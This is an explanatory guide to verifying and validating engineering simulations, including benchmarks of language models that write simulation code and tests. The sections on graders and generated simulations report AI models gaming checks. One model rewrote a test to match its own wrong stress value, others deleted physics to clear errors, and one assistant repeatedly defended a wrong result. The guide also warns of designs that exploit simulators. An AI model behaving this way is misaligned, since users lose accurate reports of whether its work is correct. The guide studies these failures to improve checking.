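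Adding an artificial heat source usually means changing the program, which a user of commercial software may be unable to do. *Nonintrusive Manufactured Solutions for Non-Decomposing Ablation in Two Dimensions* (2021) describes a method that avoids this for simulations of surfaces that wear away in extreme heat. The method starts from solutions that already satisfy the heat equation and manufactures the boundary conditions instead of a heat source, so the code doesn't have to change.

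A program that models the flow and the metal together needs a test for each equation, because the expected order of accuracy may differ. *Implicit-adjoint finite-volume topology optimization of two-dimensional conjugate heat transfer* (2026) reports an observed order of 0.81 for the part that carries heat along with the flow. That is reasonable for a first-order method but would suggest a problem in a second-order one.

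An energy balance is a quicker check, and the checker can repeat it on every run. At steady state, the heat entering from the gas must equal the heat leaving with the coolant. In the wall, 3,000 × 460.3 and 4,500 × 306.9 both come to 1.38 MW/m². A mismatch can mean the program stopped before it finished solving, or heat is leaking through a surface the user forgot to define.

A perfect heat balance doesn't prove that the temperatures are right. If someone typed 2,250 instead of 4,500 for the coolant side, the outer surface would come out at 1,362 K, and the heat would still balance. A program written by a language model can contain the same kind of silent error.

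### Estimating the error that remains

Even a correct program gives only an approximate result on a finite mesh. Suppose that the checker builds a two-dimensional section of the blade and runs it on three meshes, halving the spacing everywhere each time. The peak temperatures, which are invented for this example, are 1,272 K on the coarse mesh, 1,263 K on the medium one and 1,260 K on the fine one. The exact solution is unknown, but the changes between meshes give an estimate of the observed order:

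p = ln((1,272 − 1,263) / (1,263 − 1,260)) / ln 2 = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.58

Each refinement changes the peak by a third as much as the one before. If that continued indefinitely, the remaining changes would be 1 K, 1/3 K, 1/9 K and so on, which add up to 1.5 K. The extrapolated peak is therefore 1,258.5 K. This is called Richardson extrapolation, after Lewis Fry Richardson. Roy recounts that Richardson used it to improve his hand-calculated estimates of the stresses in a masonry dam.

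The grid convergence index turns the estimate into a margin by multiplying it by a safety factor. Expressed in kelvin, it is

1.25 × (1,263 − 1,260) / (2^1.58 − 1) = 1.25 × 3 / 2 ≈ 1.9 K

Roy explains that a factor of 1 would give only 50% confidence, because the true value is as likely to lie beyond the estimate as short of it. The usual advice is to use a factor of 1.25 when three meshes confirm the expected order, and 3 when there are only two meshes and the order is assumed.

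The invented case lies between these situations. If the program is second-order, an observed order of 1.58 suggests the coarse mesh may be too coarse for the theory to apply. Using a safety factor of 3 widens the margin to 4.5 K. A fourth mesh would help settle the order, because the next change should be about 1 K if the order is 1.58 and 0.75 K if it is 2.

For this operator, a fourth mesh is unnecessary. The peak is 55 K above the limit of 1,205 K, so the verdict is the same whether the margin is 1.9 K or 4.5 K. If the peak had been 1,207 K, the verdict could have depended on the mesh error.

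The error can be smaller or larger than the difference between the results from two meshes, depending on the order of the numerical method and the refinement ratio. In Roy's example, a 5% difference means an error of about 0.7% for a third-order method with a refinement ratio of 2, but 9.1% for a first-order method with a ratio of 1.5. Estimating the error this way also requires a smooth solution, so the estimate may be unreliable at a sharp corner, such as the edge of a cooling hole.

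Many programs solve their equations by repeatedly improving a guess, and stopping too early adds another error. Roy recommends putting the current solution back into the equations and measuring how far they are from balancing, because small changes between steps can also mean that the program is converging slowly or has stalled. He advises making the error from stopping early at least 100 times smaller than the mesh error, so that it doesn't distort the observed order. In the blade example, that means no more than about 0.015 K.

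### Simulations as automatic graders

An evaluator can reuse one simulation to grade many answers to the same question. This works particularly well for design questions, which may have too many correct answers to list in a key, so a grader using one would mark some good designs wrong.

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 such tasks in nine fields, including structures, control systems, robotics and electronics. Contributors wrote a description, a scoring guide, a test script and a reference design for each task, and reviewers checked them. The script extracts the design from a model's answer, tests it, usually in a simulation, and compares the result with the requirements. It then produces a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log. The scoring guides contain 473 items in total, so a design that meets only some requirements can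 earn partial credit.

Twelve models from 2024 and early 2025 attempted the tasks three times each. The best, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.38%, and GPT-4o passed 15.68%. All twelve failed every attempt at the five tasks on analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals.

On 71 of the tasks, the team also returned the test results to four of the models and let them try again. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%, but the analog circuits still failed.

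The simulator showed that a design had failed but not why the model had gone wrong, so people read the failed answers and labelled the causes. An answer could have more than one label. Guo and colleagues assigned 111 labels to 70 tasks that o4-mini had failed. The table shows the distribution of labels for two other models.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Missing engineering knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
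| Breaking a stated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Applying a familiar solution that didn't fit | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Invented content | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Calculation error | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Calculation errors were rare, so recomputing the arithmetic would have revealed few of these failures. A broken constraint is easier to detect because the simulator can measure the quantity and compare it with the limit.

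Newer models do better, although no result is directly comparable with the 34.38%. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 92 of the tasks. It averaged 51.9 points out of 100 without tools, and 65.4 in a system that monitors simulations as they run and corrects problems. These averages include partial credit, so they are not pass rates. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) tested 15 model configurations on analog circuit tasks. The share of tasks on which a configuration met every requirement ranged from 8.0% to 78.0%. The tasks differ from those in EngDesign, but the results show that current models can solve at least some problems in a field where older models scored zero.

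Simulations can also reveal faults that simpler automatic checks miss. In *HWE-Bench* (2026), which covers circuit-board designs, the average pass rate was 71.84% on checks of fixed rules about how parts connect and 58.65% on simulations of how the circuits behave.

### Running, qualifying and performing well

A simulation that runs can still be a poor model of the system. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with 101 tasks in Simulink, a program for building simulations from connected blocks. In each task, an AI agent receives a description of a system, such as an electric drive axle, and has to build a working model of it.

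The grader first checks that the agent delivered a file that runs, and that the model contains the required parts and connections and produces valid output. It then tests each model that passes in several scenarios, such as a heavy load, a fault or a sudden change, and gives it up to six scores for qualities including accuracy, robustness and response to changes. The grader combines these scores in a weighted geometric mean, so a zero for any quality makes the overall score zero.

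The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code tool, delivered a file in 94.72% of attempts. The file ran in 86.47%, and the model passed the third check in 76.90%. Its overall score was 42.86, compared with 96.01 for the reference models. GPT-5.5 scored 41.72, which is not a statistically significant difference. For simulations of offshore structures, *OceanCoder* (2026) also counts programs that run separately from those that also pass the engineering checks.

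Resemblance to a reference model was a poor guide to quality. Experts judged that 39 of the 95 models Claude Opus 4.8 delivered in one run closely followed the reference, but seven of those 39 scored zero. Two models with very different structures scored 85.10 and 80.07.

Two experts rated 30 models from that run without seeing the grader's results, to check whether the scores matched engineering judgement. The Spearman correlation between the scores and the experts' average ratings was 0.94, where 1 means the same ranking. It was 0.88 for the 18 models with scores above zero.

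This is good evidence that the grader scores better models above worse ones. But the sample was small and came from one system, and it deliberately ranged from excellent models to complete failures, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A rank correlation also can't show whether the pass mark is in the right place, because adding 10 points to every score would leave the order unchanged. The experts saw the simulation outputs before giving their ratings, so their agreement doesn't show that the simulations match real machines.

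### What the simulator leaves unscored

A grader scores only what its designers chose to measure. In SimuVerity, experts looked at the diagrams of 31 models that had scored at least 70 and found eight severely disordered, with overlapping blocks or connections that were hard to trace. The disorder didn't affect the simulation, but it would make these models harder for another engineer to check or change. A grader also doesn't score cost, ease of manufacture or the quality of the explanation unless someone writes a test for them.

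Partial credit can hide a serious failure. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* gives the example of a circuit that earns credit for low power while failing its requirement for gain, the amount by which it amplifies a signal. An engineer who needs a working amplifier should check whether the circuit meets each essential requirement before looking at the total score.

A model that can run the simulator while it works may learn to produce designs that score well in the simulator but don't meet the engineering need. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call this "simulation exploitation" and warn that such designs could fail or be unsafe in reality. Frontier-Eng, a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks from Einsia, keeps its grading programs fixed while agents repeatedly improve their designs. This stops an agent from changing the grader, but not from exploiting a gap in it. Agreement with a simulator is therefore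 weaker evidence when the model has used that simulator to adjust its answer.

Whether the sample answer passes depends on the grader's design. A grader that compares its 1,190 K with the wall's average of 1,198 K and allows 15 K either way will pass it, but one that uses the outer surface temperature instead will fail it. Neither will detect that the cited paper reports a different quantity, and both could reject a correct answer for a film-cooled blade because the wall model doesn't include film cooling.

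An evaluator can find some of these gaps by testing the grader on answers with known faults. Each reference design in EngDesign shows that a good design can pass, but not that bad designs fail. For the blade, the evaluator could submit one answer that gives the inner surface's 1,157 K as the temperature of the hottest metal, and another that gives the right temperature but cites an invented source. If the grader passes the first, it needs a better temperature test. If it passes the second, the evaluator has to check sources separately.

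## Finding errors in simulations written by a language model

A checker who can't spare days or weeks to build a simulation can ask a language model to write it. The model may produce an input file within minutes, but the file needs checking as much as the sample answer did. The main danger is silent errors, which give no sign when the simulation runs.

### Why convergence proves little

When a solver converges, it has found a solution to the equations in its input file, which may not be the equations the user intended. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, illustrate this with a simulation of a substance spreading through a rectangular plate with a round hole. They introduced five errors, one at a time. Every faulty version converged without a warning and produced a believable picture. The last column of the table adds a comparable error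 for the turbine blade.

| Part of the problem | Intended | Error | Comparable error for the blade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary condition | Nothing crosses the edge of the hole | The edge absorbs the substance | The inner surface stays at the coolant temperature |
| Source term | Something adds or removes the substance | No source | A stress simulation without the centrifugal load |
| Diffusivity | Varies from place to place | One value everywhere | The metal's conductivity used for a ceramic coating |
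| Time dependence | The concentration changes over time | Only the steady state | A steady simulation of an engine start |
| Initial condition | A given starting distribution | A different one | An engine start with a blade that is already hot |

The boundary condition error would be serious in the blade-wall model, where the outer surface should reach 1,240 K. Suppose a language model fixes the inner surface at the coolant temperature, 850 K, instead of using the coolant-side heat transfer coefficient. The coolant side then has no thermal resistance, and the heat flux becomes

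q = (1,700 − 850) / (1/3,000 + 0.0015/25) ≈ 2.16 MW/m²

The simulation gives an outer surface temperature of 980 K, which is 260 K too low. The run converges, the heat entering the wall equals the heat leaving it, and a finer mesh gives the same temperatures. A checker who relied only on these tests would wrongly conclude that the metal is 225 K below the operator's limit of 1,205 K. In an example from Song and colleagues, a language model made the same substitution, which caused errors of about 80 K near the surface.

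### Reading the equations back from the file

Song and colleagues developed a way to find such errors in input files for MOOSE, an open-source finite element program. These files consist of named blocks, and each physics block adds a term to an equation or a condition at a boundary. A reader with the program's documentation can translate the blocks back into equations:

| Block | Meaning |
|---|---|
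| HeatConduction | Heat conduction, −∇·(k∇T) |
| HeatConductionTimeDerivative | Heat stored as the temperature changes, ρc_p ∂T/∂t |
| HeatSource | Heat generated inside the body |
| ConvectiveHeatFluxBC | Convection at a surface, q = h(T − T∞) |
| DirichletBC | A fixed value at a surface |

Someone reading the faulty file for the blade wall would find the error before anyone runs the simulation, because the inner surface has a DirichletBC block where it should have a ConvectiveHeatFluxBC.

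The automated method works as follows:

1. A language model turns the user's description into a list of the intended equation terms, boundary conditions, initial conditions, coefficients and time dependence.
2. The model writes the input file from this list.
3. An ordinary program reads the file and reconstructs the equations from its blocks.
4. The program compares the two sets of equations and calculates a score, which is 1 minus the weight of the mismatched items divided by the weight of all items.
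5. If the score is below 0.85, the model receives a list of the differences and corrects the file. It gets up to two rounds, and the program keeps a correction only if the score improves.

The weights reflect how much an error usually changes the physics. A missing time derivative has a weight of 4, a wrong main term 3, a wrong type of boundary condition 2 and a wrong value 1. A simplified list for the blade wall might contain heat conduction (3), the two boundary conditions (2 each) and the conductivity (1), for a total of 8. A simulation that held the inner surface at a fixed temperature would have the wrong type of boundary condition there and score 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, low enough to trigger a correction.

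The comparison doesn't use a language model, so the same two lists always produce the same score. However, the list of intended equations comes from the model's reading of the request. If the model interprets "cooled by air at 850 K" as "held at 850 K", the list and the file will contain the same mistake, and the score will be perfect. The benchmark results below avoid this problem because Song and colleagues scored the finished files against simulations written by experts.

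### What equation feedback improved

The benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 cases. Almost half are about heat conduction, and the rest cover subjects such as flow through porous materials and the deformation of solids. Song and colleagues compared two repair methods, one guided only by error messages from running the file and one guided by differences in the equations. All percentages in the table are shares of the 220 cases.

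| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran and scored at least 0.85 | Ran but scored below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Execution | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| | Equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Execution | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| | Equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Execution | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| | Equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

With execution feedback, about half of the simulations that ran fell below the threshold, and about a third still did with equation feedback. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, may make fewer of these errors.

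A case counted as "ran" if MOOSE finished normally, began solving before the first error, or showed no error for two seconds. Some of these cases may therefore have failed later, in which case the user would have noticed.

Error messages can even make a simulation worse, because a model can easily clear an error by deleting the block that caused it. In one elasticity problem, the model removed the stress blocks, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero. In another test, Song and colleagues told DeepSeek V4 Flash to aim for files that MOOSE would accept, simplifying the problem if necessary. The number accepted rose from 4 to 16 out of 20. One of these files was supposed to simulate heat and carbon spreading through a two-dimensional steel part, but it simulated only heat along a one-dimensional line.

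Part of the improvement in the table probably comes from listing the equations before writing the file, because only the runs with equation feedback included that step. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.744 when it wrote files directly, 0.800 when it listed the equations first and 0.816 when it also received feedback. Feedback helped DeepSeek V4 Flash more, with averages of 0.599, 0.668 and 0.782 under the same three conditions.

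### What the score leaves out

The score doesn't assess the mesh, solver convergence, numerical error or agreement with measurements. It can also miss material values that the file defines indirectly. Song and colleagues examined 766 imperfect files that models had written without feedback. In 12.5% of them, the only errors were in coefficients or material properties, and these files still scored 0.94 on average.

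A wrong value can matter as much as a wrong equation. If the file set the blade wall's conductivity to 2.5 W/mK instead of 25, the calculated outer surface temperature would be 1,455 K instead of 1,240 K. Under the simplified list above, the file would lose 1 point out of 8 for this mistake, so it would score 0.875 and pass.

Equation feedback did not improve the coefficients either. In the runs behind the table, all three models scored lower on coefficients with equation feedback than with execution feedback. DeepSeek V4 Flash's coefficient score fell from 0.729 to 0.609. Some of this drop may come from the scoring program, which in one example failed to read a diffusivity that the file stored as text. Song and colleagues propose a second score for material values and coefficients. Of the 176 files for which they could calculate it, 32 had the right equations but poor agreement on these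 values.

The method also requires a program whose input corresponds closely to equations. It worked in small trials with four other tools, but Song and colleagues note that OpenFOAM, a widely used CFD program, does not expose its equations in the same way.

### Wrong results with convincing explanations

A language model can also justify a wrong result. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no experience of MOOSE used language models to simulate the growth of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, on copper foil in a furnace. The researcher used GPT-5.4 and later GPT-5.5 in one set of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. Asking for the complete simulation in one prompt never produced a file that converged. Building it in six stages produced versions that converged, but several of them were wrong.

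One error was in the transport term for methane, which supplies the carbon. Both assistants at first wrote this term as ∇·(uY), where u is the gas velocity and Y the methane fraction. The correct term, ∇·(ρuY), includes the density ρ, which falls to about a quarter as the gas warms from 300 K to 1,273 K in the furnace. In steady flow, conservation of mass requires ∇·(ρu) = 0, so the correct term is zero when Y is the same everywhere. The assistants' term instead equals Y∇·u, and ∇·u was about 100 per second in the hot zone because the gas was expanding. The simulation therefore removed methane near the copper even without a chemical reaction, and the result looked just like growing graphene using up methane.

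Switching off the reactions exposes this mistake, because the methane fraction should then be uniform. After the correction, the fraction differed by less than 0.01% between inlet and outlet.

Direct questioning failed to expose another error. In a version by Claude Opus 4.6, graphene covered 98.5% of the copper after half a second. When the researcher questioned this result, the assistant defended it three times in a row using the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which gas supplies it. Checking the equations by hand revealed several mistakes, including an inverted formula for the gas density.

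The expected time is easy to estimate by dividing the number of sites for carbon atoms by the rate at which atoms arrive. Chiang and He say the simulated growth was about 200 times too fast, but the site density and deposition rate they list for the GPT versions give 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ / 7.13 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 880 s, which would make the growth more than 1,000 times too fast. Either way, this division is stronger evidence than the assistant's explanations.

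A wrong input value can go unnoticed even longer. One GPT version used an inlet velocity of 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s, and nobody caught the error for 13 prompts. The test at that stage checked the ratio of the velocity in the middle of the tube to the velocity at the inlet, which is the same at any speed, so it could not reveal the error. Checking the inlet velocity by hand takes a minute. The gas flow of 100.5 cm³ per minute at standard conditions expands by a factor of about 1,044 at the furnace's low pressure and a temperature of 300 K, to about 1,750 cm³ per second. Dividing by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 cm² gives 345 cm/s, or 3.45 m/s.

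Giving the assistants explicit instructions from the literature, such as which transport equation to use, cut the prompts for the last stage from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. The graphene coverage error still occurred with these instructions. The study followed one researcher on one problem, so it cannot show how common such errors are or which model is safer.

### Knowing fluid dynamics and setting up a case

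A model that answers questions about a subject well may still be poor at simulating it. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 90 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, 24 programming tasks and 126 OpenFOAM cases. An OpenFOAM case typically needs six or seven files totalling 300 to 600 lines. The models did relatively well on the questions, but the best result was 14% on the programming tasks and 34% on the OpenFOAM cases. Success on the OpenFOAM cases was close to zero without a system that let several model agents work on a case together.

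These results come from models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are of little use for judging current ones. The tasks also differ in more than the subject knowledge they require, since a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among a few options. Even so, a model's good explanation of film cooling is weak evidence that it has set up the cooling simulation correctly.

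For the programming tasks, Somasekharan and colleagues required a program to run, come close enough to a reference solution and become more accurate on a finer mesh. They accepted a normalised mean squared error of up to 10%. Because this measure squares the errors, that limit allows a typical error of about 32% (√0.10 ≈ 0.32). The blade wall with the wrong boundary condition has a normalised mean squared error of only 5.6%, although its outer surface is 260 K too cold. It would meet the accuracy limit and fail only because a finer mesh does not reduce the error.

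### Can models write useful tests?

A checker could also ask a model to write tests for the simulation. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as successful only if it accepts a correct program and rejects programs with known errors. For example, a program that calculates the root stress of the sample blade should give 272 MPa, but gives 544 MPa if it leaves out the factor of ½. A test that only requires a positive stress would accept both results, while a test that compares the result with 272 MPa would reject the faulty program.

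FEM-Bench contains 33 introductory finite element tasks. Gemini 3 Pro was best at writing code, solving 30 of the tasks in at least one of five attempts and 26 in all five. GPT-5 was best at writing tests, with a success rate of 73.8%.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) followed this with 17 harder tasks, including permanent deformation, plate bending and vibration. Fifteen models tried each task five times without being able to run their code. The table shows some of the results.

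| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.5% | 32.9% |

A model's skill at writing simulations is a poor predictor of whether its tests will find errors. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs, but only half of its tests succeeded, while GPT-5.6 Luna was much better at testing than at programming. These results are averages, and scores differed greatly between tasks. On the plate-bending tasks, only the three OpenAI models scored above 15% for their tests.

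### Does running and revising the code help?

In an agentic workflow, a model can run its code, look at the output and revise the code before submitting it. Hamdi and colleagues tested six models with two such systems. SimpleAgent only lets the model run Python code and submit a solution, while OpenHands adds tools such as a command line and a web browser. The table shows Pass³, the estimated chance that three attempts at the same task all succeed.

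| Model | No execution | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.9% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.4% | 64.1% | 72.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.1% | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.9% | 41.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.8% | 38.2% | 37.6% |

Running the code helped some models a great deal and others not at all. Some of the losses with OpenHands occurred because the model reached its text limit before submitting anything.

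The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, called Pass@3, is much higher, at 96.5% for Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent. For example, if a model solves a task in three out of five attempts, Pass@3 is 100% because any three of them include at least one success. Pass³ is 10% because only one of the ten possible groups of three consists entirely of successes. Pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct.

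Hamdi and colleagues also studied 249 wrong programs that the agents had checked before submitting. Language models sorted the weaknesses in those checks into six groups, and a program could belong to more than one.

| Weakness | Share of the wrong programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few conditions tested | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
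| Only general properties checked | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as symmetry to confirm its equations |
| Same mistake in the program and the test | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both |
| Test changed to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with its own wrong one |
| Program changed after the test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna's untested revision produced negative accumulated plastic strain |
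| Tolerance too wide | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna's test would have accepted a displacement of zero |

These percentages cover only failures. Agents that submitted correct programs may have tested them just as poorly, so the table doesn't show how strongly each weakness predicts a wrong result.

### Separating the programmer from the tester

To avoid such weaknesses, Hamdi and colleagues tried a system with two agents. One agent wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the task description without seeing the source code. Only the tester could approve the final version. With GPT-6 Astra as programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%. With the roles reversed, the figures were 91.8% and 84.7%.

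In one task about a rubber-like material, Fable's first program matched an exact solution almost perfectly, but Astra found errors by testing it with other loads and meshes. One test moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should move every point inside equally, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and corrected it. The exact solution didn't reveal the mistake because it involved the same deformation everywhere.

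It is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the roles. Hamdi and colleagues did not test Astra or Fable alone in SimpleAgent, and Claude Opus 5 gained 11 points in Pass³ just by running and revising its own code. In the stronger pairing, the tester was the model with the lower test-writing score, so that score may not predict how well a model tests a real program. Two models may also share a misconception, which is a problem whenever one model checks another.

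### A procedure for checking a generated simulation

Before asking for the simulation, the checker should write down its equations, boundary conditions and input values by hand. For the blade wall, these are steady heat conduction without a heat source, convection on both sides, and the temperatures, heat transfer coefficients, thickness and conductivity from the wall model. The checker should also recalculate at this point any value calculated from other data, like the inlet velocity in the graphene study.

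The checker can then read the equations back from the input file, block by block, and compare them with the handwritten ones. The boundary conditions are a good place to start, because they were wrong or missing in 56–66% of the files that the three main models in Song and colleagues' study wrote without feedback. If a block is unfamiliar, the program's documentation is a better guide to it than the language model that used it. The checker also needs to trace each material value to where the file defines it.

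The checker next runs a case with a known answer. In the flat-wall test, a simulation that fixes the inner surface at 850 K would fail, because the correct temperature there is 1,157 K. An easier case might not reveal the error. For example, if the checker set every gas, coolant and surface temperature in the file to 1,000 K, even the faulty simulation would correctly give 1,000 K throughout. A manufactured solution is a stricter test of the program itself.

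The known answer must also match the simulated geometry. In smooth, fully developed flow, the velocity in the middle is twice the average in a round tube but only 1.5 times the average between parallel plates. Chiang and He's flow test used a factor of two, so it would reject a correct simulation of flow between plates.

For a shape without a known answer, the checker can change one input and predict the effect before running the simulation again. The wall formula gives these changes in the outer surface temperature:

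| Change | Correct simulation | Inner surface fixed at the coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant-side coefficient halved | 122 K hotter | no change |
| Conductivity halved | 41 K hotter | 95 K hotter |
| Coolant 20 K hotter | 11 K hotter | 17 K hotter |

Halving the coolant-side coefficient reveals the mistake most clearly, because the faulty simulation doesn't use that coefficient. In a two-dimensional section the changes will differ somewhat from these values, but a change of zero would still mean that something is wrong. When building a more complicated simulation, the checker should repeat such tests after adding each piece of physics, while there are still few places to look for an error.

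Someone other than the programmer should write tests from the handwritten equations, without looking at the code. If another language model does this, it should not see the first model's explanation of its results. The tests need to run on the exact version that produces the final answer, including any last-minute corrections. To find out whether the tests can detect errors, the checker can put some into a copy of the code, such as a fixed inner temperature or a conductivity ten times too low. If the tests still pass, they need improving before anyone relies on the simulated metal temperature.

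## Comparing simulations with measurements

A simulation can accurately solve the equations the engineer intended and still give the wrong temperature for a real blade, because those equations or their inputs may be wrong. The tests described so far compare a program with exact solutions, finer meshes or the intended equations. Validation compares it with a measurement, so it can reveal such errors.

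### What a correct solution leaves uncertain

Gas flowing past a turbine blade is turbulent, and its smallest eddies are usually too small for any practical mesh to resolve. Most CFD programs replace them with a turbulence model, a set of approximate equations that often treats the eddies as additional viscosity. Researchers fit the constants in these equations to measurements of simpler flows. A finer mesh gives a more accurate solution to the approximate equations, but it doesn't make the equations describe the flow any better.

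Two programs can also get different results from the same turbulence model. *UFR 4-05 Evaluation*, from the European flow and combustion research network ERCOFTAC, describes two programs that both used the Spalart model. One reproduced the measured pressures well, while the other gave a wrong pressure gradient in the main part of the flow. The model's immaturity in the early 1990s, which ERCOFTAC blames, can't be the whole explanation, because the first program got good results with the same model.

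The wall model doesn't simulate the gas, so it needs a heat transfer coefficient for each side of the wall. Engineers often take these coefficients from formulas fitted to experiments. Materials and manufacturing add more uncertainty. Two specimens of the same alloy can rupture at quite different times under the same load, and a cast wall is never exactly as thick as the drawing shows.

In the next table, one input of the wall model changes at a time. The sizes of the changes are illustrative, and the lives come from the creep formula in the constructed sample answer.

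| Input | Change | Outer surface | Computed life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,240 K | 1,090 h |
| Gas-side coefficient | 20% lower | 1,193 K | 8,600 h |
| | 20% higher | 1,278 K | 220 h |
| Coolant-side coefficient | 20% higher | 1,210 K | 3,970 h |
| | 20% lower | 1,278 K | 220 h |
| Wall thickness | 1.3 mm instead of 1.5 mm | 1,234 K | 1,420 h |
| | 1.7 mm instead of 1.5 mm | 1,246 K | 850 h |
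| Larson–Miller parameter | 2% higher | 1,240 K | 3,150 h |
| | 2% lower | 1,240 K | 380 h |

If the engineer knows the gas-side coefficient only to within 20%, the computed life could be anywhere from 220 to 8,600 hours, a factor of almost 40. An operator who needs 5,000 hours can't make a decision with that result, and a finer mesh won't narrow the range.

Wall thickness has a much smaller effect here, but small details of shape can matter more in other simulations. In ERCOFTAC's *AC 6-08 CFD Simulations*, three simulations of a compressor stage all gave a choke margin 3.5–4% higher than measured. (A compressor chokes when it can't pass any more flow.) The simulated blades lacked the fillet, a small rounded corner where the blade meets the hub, and ERCOFTAC attributes the whole difference to this omission.

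### Judging the difference

ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, gives a method for comparing a simulated value, S, with a measured value, D. The comparison error is

E = S − D

This difference contains the error of the model itself, but also numerical error, errors in the inputs and measurement error. If the last three are independent, the engineer can combine their standard uncertainties into a validation uncertainty:

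u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

Suppose someone measures the outer surface of the blade at the root and gets 1,215 K, with an uncertainty of 10 K. Both numbers are invented, and so is a numerical uncertainty of 2 K. The input uncertainty is 43 K, half the distance between the 1,193 K and 1,278 K that result from changing the gas-side coefficient by 20% either way. This treats the 20% as one standard uncertainty and ignores the other inputs. The comparison is then

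E = 1,240 − 1,215 = 25 K

u_val = √(2² + 43² + 10²) ≈ 44 K

The 25 K difference is smaller than the 44 K uncertainty, so a wrong coefficient could explain the whole difference even if the model were perfect. But the model could also be wrong by 25 K or more, with a wrong coefficient offsetting part of the error. The comparison therefore can't show whether the model has an error of that size.

Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, explain that E is the centre of an interval that should contain the model error, and that u_val sets the interval's width. ASME uses E ± 2u_val for a 95% probability when the errors follow a normal distribution. For the blade, this interval runs from about −63 to 113 K, which is too wide to help an operator who needs the temperature to within about 15 K.

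Eça and colleagues also stress that the procedure isn't a pass/fail test. Treating it as one would reward poorly known inputs, because a larger uncertainty makes agreement easier. If the gas-side coefficient were uncertain by 40% instead of 20%, the input uncertainty would be about 87 K, and a simulation that missed the measurement by 80 K would "agree within the uncertainty".

An engineer can use the same formula to decide what to improve. Eliminating the mesh error would hardly change the 44 K, and halving the measurement uncertainty would reduce it only to 43 K. Halving the uncertainty of the gas-side coefficient would reduce it to 23 K. Even then, the 95% interval would include zero, so the model could still be perfect. To rule that out with a difference of 25 K, the engineer would have to know the coefficient to within about 3.5%.

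The invented measurement is more useful to this operator than the simulation. It is 10 K above the limit of 1,205 K for a life of 5,000 hours, although its uncertainty is also 10 K. By this measurement, the sample answer of 1,190 K would be 25 K too low for the outer surface, and the simulation is 25 K too high.

The measured and simulated values must describe the same quantity at the same place. A sensor inside the wall should read less than the outer surface temperature, so its reading would differ from the simulated surface temperature even if the simulation were perfect. Some measured values are also calculated from several readings, whose errors may be related. If the sensors for the gas, metal and coolant all read 10 K too high, the metal temperature is wrong by 10 K, but the overall cooling effectiveness is correct because it uses only temperature differences. ASME provides separate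 procedures for directly measured values, values calculated from several readings, and readings that share a source of error.

### Applying the result to another blade

A comparison under V&V 20 covers one quantity under the conditions of one experiment. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides, calls the conditions with measurements the validation domain and the conditions in which someone wants to use the model the intended-use domain. The model interpolates between tested conditions and extrapolates beyond them. In the slides' example, a model of rush-hour traffic needs data from rush hour rather than from a quiet Sunday morning. Likewise, a blade simulation compared with measurements only at gas temperatures up to 1,500 K has to extrapolate to the sample blade's 1,700 K.

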